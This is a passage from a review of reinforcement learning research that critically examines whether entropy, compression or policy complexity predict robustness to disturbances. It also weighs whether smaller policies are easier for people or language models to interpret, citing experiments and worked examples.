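Every experiment so far compares one training method with another. But someone who wants to use variability as a proxy for robustness has several finished policies and needs to know which will cope best with disturbances. The experiments would answer this only if the training methods changed nothing except variability, and they change much more. RPC gives the agent a predictor that can fill in for missing observations, and it teaches the agent to keep its distance from other cars. TERL's policies earned more reward to begin with. The low-dimensional robots earned less and may have moved more slowly. Any of these differences could affect robustness, even if the regularity of the actions had no effect.

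Measurements of undisturbed behaviour can't establish whether less varied behaviour is more robust. Suppose a deterministic policy makes a robot walk well in a noise-free simulator. An engineer records its actions and builds a second controller that plays them back from the same starting position without using any sensors. As long as nothing disturbs them, the two controllers take the same actions in the same states, so all four measures give them identical values. Their robustness is very different, however. Sensor noise doesn't affect the second controller, but a push will probably knock the robot over because the controller can't react.

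The recording is an artificial case, and variability might still predict robustness among the policies that training algorithms usually produce. To find out, researchers would need to keep the training method fixed, collect many trained policies with similar returns, measure how varied each one's behaviour is, and disturb them all.

You and colleagues did part of the work for such a test on one walking task, where they trained TERL with three strengths of penalty and compressed the resulting trajectories. A penalty ten times stronger than their usual setting reduced the file size by only 2%, but one a hundred times stronger halved it. They reported no returns or disturbance tests for these policies. Disturbance tests would have shown whether policies from the same method become more robust as they become more compressible. They would also have helped to explain TERL's advantage at its usual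 setting, where the penalty may have had little effect on compressibility.

The method of Stefansson and Johansson could remove another confounding factor, differences in return. Their first algorithm finds all the plans that earn the highest possible reward, then searches among them for one with low execution complexity. Comparing that plan with a more complex one from the same set would keep return equal. They aimed to find simple plans and did not study robustness.

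### When low policy complexity means random action

A study from September 2026 shows what can happen when training reduces policy complexity directly. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a model of how people learn with limited attention and memory. They modified SARSA, a classic algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each state. Their version, MI-SARSA, changes the reward to

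$$\hat r_t = r_t - \beta\big[\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \log p(a_t)\big],$$

where $p(a)$ is a running average of how often the agent has taken action $a$ anywhere. If the agent goes left with probability 0.8 in the current state but only 0.2 overall, going left costs $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, multiplied by $\beta$. Averaged over a run, the term in brackets is the policy complexity.

Wu and Sims trained agents on two small grid worlds, an 8×8 frozen lake with holes and a path beside a cliff, using penalties from 0 to 5 and 50 training runs at each setting. On both tasks, agents with lower policy complexity earned less reward. Wu and Sims report that these agents, though simpler by this measure, also varied more from one training run to another, because their actions were "more diffuse and less state-sensitive".

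Both can be true because policy complexity, $I(S;A)$, is the difference between two entropies. It is low when both entropies are low and also when both are high. Suppose a policy has two actions, left and right, and visits two states equally often.

| Chance of going left in state 1, state 2 | $H(A)$ | $H(A\mid S)$ | $I(S;A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 75%, 25% | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
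| 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 100%, 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The first policy is completely predictable to anyone who knows the state. Adding randomness makes its behaviour harder to predict but reduces its policy complexity from 1 bit to 0.19 and then to zero. The last policy always goes left, so its complexity is also zero. Policy complexity alone can't distinguish this policy from one that flips a coin, but reporting $H(A)$ and $H(A\mid S)$ separately would.

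MI-SARSA tends towards the random kind when a task needs several different actions. Crossing the lake takes moves right and down, so the agent's average behaviour mixes the two. The penalty pulls the policy in every cell towards that mixture, including cells where one of the moves leads into a hole. The algorithm also samples its actions, giving higher probabilities to those that look better, so some randomness is always present. Saanum and colleagues avoided the problem in their main comparison by making their trained policies deterministic before measuring them. The second entropy is then zero, so low policy complexity can only mean that a few actions account for most of the behaviour.

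The claim about variation between training runs needs some caution, because Wu and Sims contradict it in a figure caption, where they write that the variance on the cliff task was larger at higher complexity. The lower return appears on both tasks.

Wu and Sims also tested how the agents responded to changes in their environment. They moved each agent through 20 versions of its grid world, with 100 episodes in each, and compared its first 20 episodes in each new version with its last 20 in the previous one. Agents with a weak penalty lost a lot of return at each switch but eventually reached higher returns. As the penalty increased, the losses shrank and the eventual return steadily fell.

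This looks like the robustness that supporters of simple behaviour expect, but part of it may arise only because the heavily penalised agents had little performance to lose. With the strongest penalties, some agents did better just after a switch than just before it. Wu and Sims suggest that these agents were learning so slowly that they were still improving when the world changed.

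## The view that randomness in training makes policies robust

Many training methods reward the policy for acting at random. The reasoning is that an agent that has practised many ways of doing a task can still do it when one of them stops working.

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal on an empty table. Standard training produced a policy that took the same route every time, while training with a bonus for randomness produced one that used many routes. When they put an obstacle on the table after training, the standard policy almost always hit it, while the more random policy often went around it.

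The benefit of randomness depends on how obstacles are placed. Suppose two routes are equally good and an obstacle blocks one of them. A policy that always goes left succeeds every time or never, depending on which route is blocked, while a policy that chooses by coin flip succeeds half the time in either case. If the obstacle is equally likely to be on either route, both policies have a 50% chance. The random policy does better only in the worst case, when the left route is blocked.

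### The maximum-entropy objective

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the entropy of the policy's action probabilities to the reward at every step:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The coefficient $\alpha$, called the temperature, sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. Papers on this method measure entropy with natural logarithms, so 1 bit is about 0.69 units (nats). The best policy under this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the expected return after that action, including future entropy bonuses. If two actions have $Q$ values of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy almost always takes the better action.

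The policy can therefore be precise where mistakes are heavily penalised and more random elsewhere. In a navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine's agent moved with little randomness past regions that carried a large penalty, then varied its path more in the second half of the episode, where it often got around a new obstacle. An ordinary policy with the same amount of noise added at every step could also get around the obstacle, but it strayed into the penalised regions.

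### What the theorem covers

Eysenbach and Levine first consider an adversary who sees the policy and then changes the rewards. In a task with one step and a temperature of 1, the adversary may replace the rewards $r$ with any $\tilde r$ that satisfies

$$\log\sum_a \exp\big(r(a)-\tilde r(a)\big) \le c,$$

where $c$ is the adversary's budget. The policy's expected reward under the worst such change is exactly $\mathbb E[r] + \mathcal H(\pi) - c$. Since $c$ is the same for every policy, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy also has the best worst case. The table applies this to their example of two actions that pay 2 and 1, with an illustrative budget of 1.

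| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Better action 73% of the time | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| Each action half the time | 1.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |

Against the second policy, the adversary lowers the better reward from 2 to 1.31 and raises the other from 1 to 1.31. This set of disturbances is quite specific, since the adversary has to raise one reward to stay within its budget.

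Eysenbach and Levine omit the constant, so their worst-case reward is $r - \log\pi(a\mid s)$. With a finite set of actions, this is never lower than the original reward, so taken literally, the adversary does no harm. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) write the budget explicitly in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The constant changes the return that the theorem guarantees, but not which policy is best.

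*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) extends the reward theorem from entropy to a wider family of training objectives. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse, that for any collection of reward functions, some reward makes maximum-entropy training produce the policy with the best worst-case performance across that collection. But that reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

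Changes in the physics are harder to cover. For these, Eysenbach and Levine train on a "pessimistic" reward,

$$\bar r = \tfrac1T\log r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal H[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t].$$

The logarithm penalises very low rewards heavily, and the second term favours situations whose outcome is already uncertain, which an adversary should find harder to exploit. They prove that maximum-entropy training on $\bar r$ maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return for the original reward $r$. The bound holds for physics close enough to the training physics, and the permitted difference grows with the policy's entropy. In one example, the adversary makes the motion noisier and shifts it by $\beta$ at each step. The shift must satisfy $\tfrac12\beta^2 + 5.65 \le \epsilon$, so the adversary can shift the motion only if the budget $\epsilon$ exceeds 5.65.

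The guarantee is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. Running a maximum-entropy algorithm on an ordinary reward gives a bound for a different reward. The original reward must be positive, and calculating $\bar r$ requires knowing how random the physics is in each state, unless it is equally random everywhere. The set of disturbances covered differs from those that control engineers normally use, and Eysenbach and Levine say that robustness appears only at relatively high temperatures. The theorem also doesn't cover sensor noise, because it assumes that the policy sees the true state. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues suggest that the result might extend to noisy sensors if the state were replaced by a probability distribution over possible states and the set of disturbances were adapted to match.

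Adding an entropy bonus can be exactly equivalent to preparing for the worst case over a set of rewards, but not over a set of possible physics. Ashlag and colleagues prove that the worst-case return over a set of possible physics never equals the ordinary return plus a term that depends only on the policy and the original physics. For example, if every reward in a task is zero, no change in the physics can alter the return, but the entropy term is still there.

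(A similar check suggests that Eysenbach and Levine's lower bound is missing a constant too. Take a one-step task that always pays 1, with two actions and two next states, all equally likely. The inequality as printed would require 1.69 to be at least 4.)

### Tests with obstacles and pushes

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments support the method better than the theorem does. In one test, they moved the puck after 20 steps. All the policies did well when it stayed in place, but only the one trained at the highest temperature did well when it was moved far. The policies differed only in training temperature, so this is cleaner evidence than the obstacle test, which compared two algorithms.

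One experiment tested policies for inserting a peg into a hole by searching for the worst place to move the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and at larger shifts both failed. On benchmarks that changed the robot's mass, maximum-entropy training with a high temperature, which gives randomness more weight, did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness, over five training runs.

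Random actions do not guarantee varied routes, however. Ashlag and colleagues argue that an entropy bonus on actions usually spreads noise along one main path, which helps with small disturbances but can fail completely when a large obstacle blocks that path. If each of 100 steps added an independent sideways error of 1 millimetre, the typical drift would be only 10 millimetres, too little to get around a wide obstacle. Ashlag and colleagues instead reward the agent for spreading its time over many states. On an obstacle task similar to Eysenbach and Levine's, agents trained this way often found a way around. The benefit shrank when the algorithm had few trial runs to estimate how the agent spread its time.

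### Keeping away from danger

Randomness in training can also help a policy that never acts randomly in use. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) trained policies with an entropy bonus and a penalty for failure, then tested them using only the most likely action in each state.

They illustrate the effect on a grid with a cliff. Away from the edge, the agent has four safe moves, so its entropy can reach $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Beside the cliff it has three, so the maximum is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. An agent rewarded for entropy therefore prefers squares with more safe moves, and its most likely path moves away from the cliff as the temperature rises.

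The same happened on a pendulum task that rewarded leaning towards 40 degrees and penalised falling past 90. At higher temperatures the policy kept the pendulum closer to upright, and in 100 test episodes per setting it tolerated stronger noise on its actions, although it had trained without any. A simulated one-legged hopper also became more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and some policies trained at high temperatures stood still.

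Massiani and colleagues measure how often a policy avoids failure, whereas robustness as defined at the start concerns lost return. A hopper that stands still does very well on their measure even though it doesn't hop. They also found that the penalty has to grow with the temperature, because otherwise the entropy bonus eventually outweighs it and the policy becomes less safe.

### When a task needs precision

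A preference for states with many acceptable actions is harmful if success requires passing through a state with very few. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example. The agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one, then picks any number from −1 to 1. In the good state, it receives a reward of 1 for a number between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 for any other. In the bad state, it receives −1 whatever number it picks.

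At a temperature of 1, the good state is worth about $1 + \ln 0.2 = -0.61$, because the agent must choose its actions from an interval of width 0.2, and a uniform choice from that interval has entropy $\ln 0.2$. The bad state is worth $-1 + \ln 2 = -0.31$, because the agent can use the whole interval of width 2. (Discounting changes both figures slightly.) The optimal policy under this objective therefore chooses the bad state, where failure is certain, so more training won't help. SAC, the maximum-entropy algorithm on which LZ-SAC and TERL build, did learn to choose the bad state, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, learned to choose the good one.

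The failure depends on the temperature. At 0.1, the two states would be worth about 0.84 and −0.93, and the agent would choose correctly. But lowering the temperature also reduces the robustness associated with high entropy in the theorem and the puck experiment.

Zhang and colleagues report the same problem in a more realistic simulation, where a four-rotor drone had to follow a path. SAC learned quickly with a simplified model of flight, but it always failed with a realistic model, while PPO could succeed.

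### Fifty policies on two chaotic systems

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues tested whether entropy in training protects against sensor noise. They used two chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly: the Lorenz system of three equations, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes an unstable wave pattern. They trained fifty policies with PPO, ten at each of five starting temperatures, including zero. The training observations had no noise.

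The entropy bonus shrank steadily and reached zero after a quarter of training. For the remaining three quarters, all the policies trained on the same objective, so any lasting difference between the settings must come from the early phase. The theorem above also does not apply directly, because the finished policies were no longer maximising entropy.

They then added noise to the observations at three strengths, starting the systems from several points near their equilibria. They measured the excess risk under noise as a share of the cost without noise. On the Lorenz system, policies trained with more entropy generally had lower excess risk, up to the highest setting. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, excess risk fell up to an intermediate entropy setting and then rose, especially at the highest.

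### The product of layer norms

To explain the pattern, Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues looked for a property of the trained networks that followed it. One candidate was how much a network could magnify a small error in its input. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights $\theta^i$, and the norm of that table is the most it can stretch any input. With $l$ layers, the measure is

$$\mathcal M = \prod_{i=1}^{l} \lVert\theta^i\rVert.$$

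If two layers have norms of 3 and 2, and the function between them doesn't magnify differences, a sensor error of 0.01 can change the output by at most 0.06. This measure is static because it depends only on the weights. It is also a worst-case limit, so the network may be much less sensitive in the states it visits.

On the Lorenz system, the product fell as entropy increased. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, it fell and then rose again at the highest entropy setting, and so did the excess risk. This match is the best evidence in the study, because a measure that only reflected the amount of entropy in training would have kept falling.

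### The trace of the Fisher information

Another candidate was how sharply the policy's action probabilities respond when its weights change slightly. The Fisher information measures this, and its trace adds up the sensitivity over all the weights:

$$\operatorname{Tr}\mathcal I(\theta) = -\operatorname{Tr}\,\mathbb E_{s,a}\big[\nabla_\theta^2\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

This measure is dynamic because it averages over the states and actions that arise when the policy runs. Less robust groups of policies generally had a larger share of high values. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, some policies trained with no entropy bonus or with the largest bonus had extremely high values, while the values for policies trained with intermediate bonuses varied much less.

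The trace is harder to interpret than the norm product. In these policies, the network outputs an average action $\mu_\theta(s)$, and the executed action varies around it with a standard deviation $\sigma$. For a single action, the trace with respect to the network's weights is

$$\operatorname{Tr}\mathcal I(\theta) = \frac{\mathbb E_s\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)\rVert^2\big]}{\sigma^2}.$$

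Doubling $\sigma$ cuts the trace to a quarter even if the network stays the same. A low trace may therefore mean that the network is less sensitive, or only that the policy acts more randomly.

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues hoped that the trace would also indicate a flat optimum, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the return. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts a proof by Lee and Yoon that a policy at a flat optimum also tolerates changes in its actions. The size of the change it tolerates depends on how far a small change in the weights moves the actions. If the weights barely affect the actions, the optimum will look flat even when errors in the actions would greatly reduce the return. A low trace and a flat optimum together could therefore be very weak evidence that a policy is robust.

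### How much the study can show

The study includes fifty policies, but its main comparison is between five settings on two systems. Having ten policies per setting makes it less likely that a group's result comes from a few lucky training runs. It doesn't show which setting would be best on another system, and the two systems tested already gave different results at the highest setting. The study used one training algorithm and one kind of disturbance, so it offers no evidence about pushes or altered physics.

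It also doesn't establish that small norms cause robustness. Entropy in training could reduce both the norms and the excess risk without a direct link between them. Comparing the ten policies within each setting would help, because they had the same bonus. If those with smaller norms also lost less under noise, the norm would be a useful proxy. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues compare the groups but don't report this relationship within them.

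### Random in training, regular in use

The case for randomness and the case for regular behaviour are often about different things, even though they seem to contradict each other. The entropy bonus applies to the probabilities from which the agent draws each action during training. The finished policy may keep drawing from those probabilities, or it may always take the most likely action, in which case its entropy in use is zero. Random choices can also produce a regular sequence of actions. For example, a robot that randomly picks one of two gaits at the start of each episode and then keeps to it is unpredictable from one episode to the next but regular within each.

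TERL penalises trajectory entropy but still rewards action entropy, because You and colleagues kept SAC's bonus for random actions. If an agent goes left or right with equal probability at a fork, it earns the bonus for 1 bit of entropy. The penalty is close to zero, because the agent's next position shows which way it went. On most tasks the bonus also started with a larger coefficient than the penalty (0.1 against 0.00001), though SAC adjusts the bonus during training.

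The entropy bonus is even closer to the penalty on policy complexity in Wu and Sims's MI-SARSA algorithm. If the agent's overall action probabilities are fixed and equal, the average penalty is a constant minus the policy's entropy, so minimising the penalty is the same as maximising entropy.

Some benefits of training with randomness disappear if the engineer removes the randomness at deployment. A policy that has learned two routes but always takes the more likely one will hit an obstacle on that route every time. But policies trained with randomness still kept away from cliffs without it in Massiani and colleagues' tests. Compression can produce similar caution, as it did in the RPC agents that stayed well behind other cars. Both methods can make a policy safer by steering it away from situations that demand precise control, but both do badly when the task requires entering those situations.

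### Rewarding a mixture of order and disorder

An entropy bonus always pushes towards equal probabilities, however random the policy already is. Serfilippi, Franceschelli and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization*, replace it with a bonus that disappears at both extremes. The method, first called Complexity-Driven Policy Optimization, takes its measure from statistical physics, where neither a perfect crystal nor a completely disordered gas counts as complex. For $N$ actions with probabilities $p_i$, the measure is

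$$C = \Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)\cdot\sum_i\Big(p_i-\frac1N\Big)^2.$$

The first factor is entropy. The second, called disequilibrium, is the distance from equal probabilities. With two actions and entropy measured in bits, the bonus behaves as follows.

| Probability of the likelier action | Entropy | Disequilibrium | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
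| 90% | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The maximum is at about 88%. Policies less certain than this are pushed towards certainty, and more certain ones are pushed towards randomness.

Serfilippi and colleagues compared this complexity bonus with the ordinary entropy bonus in PPO, using coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 and five training runs at each. On CoinRun, a platform game, large entropy coefficients badly reduced the return, while the complexity bonus did no harm at any setting. On the Atari games Asteroids and Riverraid, where high scores required some randomness, the complexity bonus matched or beat a well-tuned entropy bonus over a wider range of coefficients. They also built a version of cart-pole with several carts joined by springs and dampers. Every method solved it with up to eight carts. With nine to eleven carts, PPO without a bonus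 did much worse, and the complexity bonus depended less on its coefficient than the entropy bonus did.

Serfilippi and colleagues use "robust" to mean that the method is insensitive to the choice of coefficient, which makes the bonus useful when tuning the temperature is impractical. They didn't test the finished policies with noise, pushes or altered physics, so their results don't show whether these policies cope better with disturbances than those trained with entropy.

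The measure is also a poor way to compare policies across tasks. *Statistical Measures of Complexity*, a critique of the same formula in physics, points out that entropy grows in proportion to the size of a system, while disequilibrium does not. Suppose a policy controls several independent motors, each with two possible actions, and picks the more likely action for each motor 90% of the time. The complexity of the joint action is 0.15 for one motor, 0.64 for ten and about 0.001 for fifty, although each motor behaves the same way in all three cases.

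## Whether people understand smaller policies better

The case for small policies depends on the claim that people understand them better, but few studies have asked anyone to read a control policy. Those that have either compared policies of different types or tested a single policy. To test whether size is a good proxy for interpretability, a study would need to have people read a larger and a smaller policy of the same type. For that comparison, researchers rely on studies of classification models, which Kohler and colleagues used to check their own measures.

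### People reading policies

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Silva, Killian and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a decision tree, a decision list and a simplified neural network. Participants used each policy to work out the action for five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. They rated the tree and the list well above the network and finished faster with either of them.

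The difference in time was very consistent across participants. Friedman's test ranks each person's three times, and its statistic was 26. With 15 people and three policies, the maximum is 30, which would mean everyone's times fell in the same order. The network was also easier than a real one, because Silva and colleagues had removed the non-linear functions and reduced the weights to binary values. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have abandoned the task.

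The two hypotheses concerned ratings and time, so testing them doesn't show how often people predicted the right action. The study also varied the type of policy, and with it the amount of arithmetic, so it can't show whether a tree with five tests is easier to understand than one with fifteen.

The use of cart-pole as the task may also matter. Silva and colleagues trained a decision tree whose tests were smooth weighted sums, then made it readable by replacing each test with a comparison of a single feature. On cart-pole, this hardly changed the average return (500 before, 499.5 after). On a lunar lander task, the average return fell from 97.9 to −88, so the readable tree was no longer a good policy.

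Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, tested 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. Each participant saw four situations from the game MsPacman and a decision tree distilled from a network, and worked out which action the tree would choose. Qian and Zhao recorded the answers, the time taken and a trust rating from 1 to 5. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, used the same design with 50 people and a tree distilled by a revised method.

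Within each study, every participant traced the same tree, so neither study compares policy types or sizes. Qian and Zhao claim their method substantially improves human understanding, but the tracing task included no other policy for comparison. They list the use of a single policy as a limitation.

Reading the trees also tests a very narrow kind of understanding. A network had compressed the MsPacman screen into 16 numbers with no stated meaning, and the trees use only those numbers. In one of Qian and Zhao's examples, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 12 is below 14,173.283, feature 4 is below 2,304.729 and feature 2 is below 6,694.608. A person can follow this rule without knowing whether a ghost is nearby. Qian and colleagues point out that the features in LunarLander are physical quantities such as velocity and angle. A reading study on that task could ask people what the policy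 does when the craft tilts, but nobody could answer a comparable question about the game from the MsPacman tree.

A reader can follow a distilled tree correctly and still mispredict the original network, as with the trees that Wu and colleagues fitted to networks. For one network that played RoadRunner, another Atari game, Qian and Zhao's tree chose the same action as the network in only 54.7% of states.

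### What classifier studies found about size

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) varied both the type and size of model. Its 51 participants used decision tables, decision trees, ordinary rules and rules based on weighted sums to classify examples, and answered questions about the models. Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats. Larger models generally led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers.

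This supports using size as a proxy for how easily people understand policies of the same type. Size is less helpful for comparing different types, because a table often lists combinations separately that a tree would merge, so the easiest format to use may not be the most compact.

In *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues had 69 people answer a survey of 98 questions about trees that varied in number of leaves, depth and number of branches at each test. For some questions, people had to give the class of an example, and for others they had to say what would have to change for the tree to give a different class. The property that mattered most was the depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer the question.

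That is good evidence for measuring the work per decision, as average path length does. If a question concerns a leaf two tests from the root, the size of the rest of the tree matters less. But a survey's designers choose its questions, so its mix of shallow and deep leaves may differ from the mix a policy reaches when it runs.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested several kinds of complexity separately. They gave online participants sets of rules about an alien's food or medicine and varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms were repeated. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a suggested recommendation, or decide whether a change to the inputs would make a recommendation wrong. New concepts slowed people down more than repeated terms did, and the pattern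 was similar across the tasks and for both food and medicine.

A designer might shorten a policy by defining "unstable" as "leaning and turning to the same side" and using the new word in several rules. This reduces the number of comparisons, but the reader has to remember a definition. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that the shorter version could take longer to use, at least for someone new to it. An operator who uses the word every day may find the shorter version easier.

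### Speed, accuracy, confidence and finding mistakes

Lage and colleagues found clearer effects on response time than on accuracy. People given harder rules often worked more slowly but still got the answer right. A study that measures only accuracy could therefore miss a real difference in difficulty, especially if the questions are easy and there is no time pressure. That difference could matter in an emergency, when an operator might not have the extra time.

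Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found a more serious divergence. In experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The researchers chose models that made similar predictions, so they could vary what people saw without changing the quality of the advice.

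People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, for example about an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

People often want a readable controller so that they can catch its errors. In Bastani and colleagues' toy Pong game, a solver found the fault at the edge of the screen, but nobody has shown that a person reading the 31-node tree would have found it. Testing whether people can predict the tree's actions wouldn't show this either, because someone could correctly predict that the paddle will move left without noticing that it should move right.

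The studies also measured different things:

| Study | What differed between the models | Time | Accuracy | Confidence or other ratings | Noticing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Type | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Qian and Zhao | Nothing in the tracing task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huysmans and colleagues | Type and size | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Piltaver and colleagues | Size and shape of trees | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
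| Lage and colleagues | Length, new concepts, repetition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Number of features, visibility of weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Partly" refers to checking a suggested answer against the rules. Checking can reveal that the rules were applied wrongly, but the apartment study tested whether people noticed that the model itself was wrong.

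### Freitas's objection

Alex Freitas (2014) argued in *Comprehensible Classification Models* that a larger model can be more readable than a smaller one. Size measures only a model's form, not what its tests mean to the reader. An expert may distrust a very small model because it leaves out factors that obviously matter, and prefer a longer one that uses familiar variables in the expected way.

A larger policy can be easier to understand than a smaller one. For example, one policy for a heating system might have three nodes, with a single test on a weighted sum of temperature, humidity and the hour of the day. Another might have nine nodes, with four tests: whether anyone is home, whether it is night, whether the room is below 18 degrees and whether it is below 20 degrees. Most householders could predict when the heating will come on from the second policy but not from the first.

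This is a strong objection to comparing sizes when the tests differ in kind. It is weaker when two trees use the same familiar features and perform equally well, and most supporters of node counts rely on them only in that case. Freitas's argument is also partly about whether experts accept a model, and experts may accept a familiar-looking rule without checking it carefully.

### Formulas fitted to people's answers

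One way to allow for such differences is to learn from readers how much each part of a model should count. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues did this for mathematical formulas in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They collected 334 responses to a survey in which people worked out a formula's output or judged how it would behave when an input changed. They then fitted a linear model to the results:

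$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{f} - 4.5\,n_{c}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of symbols, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_f$ the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines, and $n_c$ the number of times one such operation is applied directly to another. Higher scores mean people should find the formula easier.

Adding one more number to a sum adds two symbols and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9. Taking the sine of a term lowers it by 4.1, about as much as four or five such additions, or by 8.6 if the term is already a sine. Hein and colleagues had decided in advance to give a hyperbolic tangent four times the weight of a plus sign. In the fitted model, an operation of that kind lowers the score about six times as much as a plus sign does, so people's answers support giving it more weight.

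The fitted score also depends less on how someone writes the formula. The two versions of DeRAN's formula for mobile networks scored 19 and 15 on Hein and colleagues' scale, a difference of about a fifth, but their fitted scores are 70.8 and 72.6.

When Virgolin and colleagues used the score instead of size to guide a search for formulas, the resulting formulas were at least as accurate at the same level of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They call these formulas "arguably" more interpretable, and the caution is appropriate because the search had selected them for high scores. The linear model also can't apply at every size, since it would give a formula with 200 symbols, half of them arithmetic operations, a score of about −11. The survey showed people formulas one at a time, so it offers no evidence about how well people understand trees or follow a controller through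 an episode.

### Language models as readers

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, replace the human reader altogether. One copy of GPT-4 receives a program and explains it in ordinary language, without programming jargon or a line-by-line account. Another copy receives only the explanation and tries to write the program again. A third checks the explanation for jargon. If the new program behaves like the old one, the explanation must have preserved what mattered. For $n$ programs in a set $\Pi$, the score is

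$$\mathrm{LINT}(\Pi,B)=\frac1n\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}B\big(\pi,\ \mathcal L_r(\mathcal L_e(\pi))\big),$$

where $\mathcal L_e$ writes the explanation, $\mathcal L_r$ rebuilds the program, and $B$ measures how similarly the two programs behave. The method makes five attempts per program and keeps the best.

Bashir and colleagues first tested their method on ten ordinary programming problems, each with a plain solution and an entry from a contest for deliberately unreadable code. The method rebuilt every plain program and none of the contest entries. In the pair they print, the plain program has 13 lines and the unreadable one has four, which supports Freitas's point.

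They then tested 20 computer-generated policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which each side gathers resources and builds an army. To make the policies harder to read, they added 10 or 23 lines that did not affect behaviour. The last column compares each original policy with another chosen at random from the same set.

| Comparison with the original policy | No added lines | 10 added | 23 added | Random other policy |
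|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states with the same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| Share of matches with the same result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 | 0.615 |
| Difference in units and resources (lower is closer) | 0.133 | 0.272 | 0.418 | 0.418 |

With 23 useless lines added, the rebuilt policy was no closer to the original than a random policy was. These lines resemble the redundant rules in Shahnazari and colleagues' Mountain Car list, which also made a simple policy look complicated. The rebuilt versions of ten human-written Java policies were more accurate, choosing the same action as the originals in 85% of states even with 71 useless lines added. GPT-4 may have done better on the Java policies because it had seen far more Java than MicroRTS code, or because the added lines made up a smaller share of longer programs.

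The test shows that a policy's score falls when useless lines are added. The idea that people's understanding falls at the same rate is an assumption, and Bashir and colleagues say user studies should remain the gold standard. They also cite 2021 work that found no existing measure reliably predicts how well programmers understand code.

A language model may contain information that the intended readers lack, so a program that it explains easily can still confuse a beginner. The score also depends on which model is used. A stronger model than GPT-4 might ignore the useless lines and give all three versions a high score, although people would find the programs no easier to understand. Bashir and colleagues warn against training policies to score well, because the explanations could then stop being interpretable.

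### Whether regular behaviour is easier to predict

None of these user studies varied how regular a policy's behaviour was. The participants who read policies saw separate states, so they couldn't have noticed whether the actions formed a pattern. You et al. say their training method produces "predictable" control, but they mean that a network can predict the actions.

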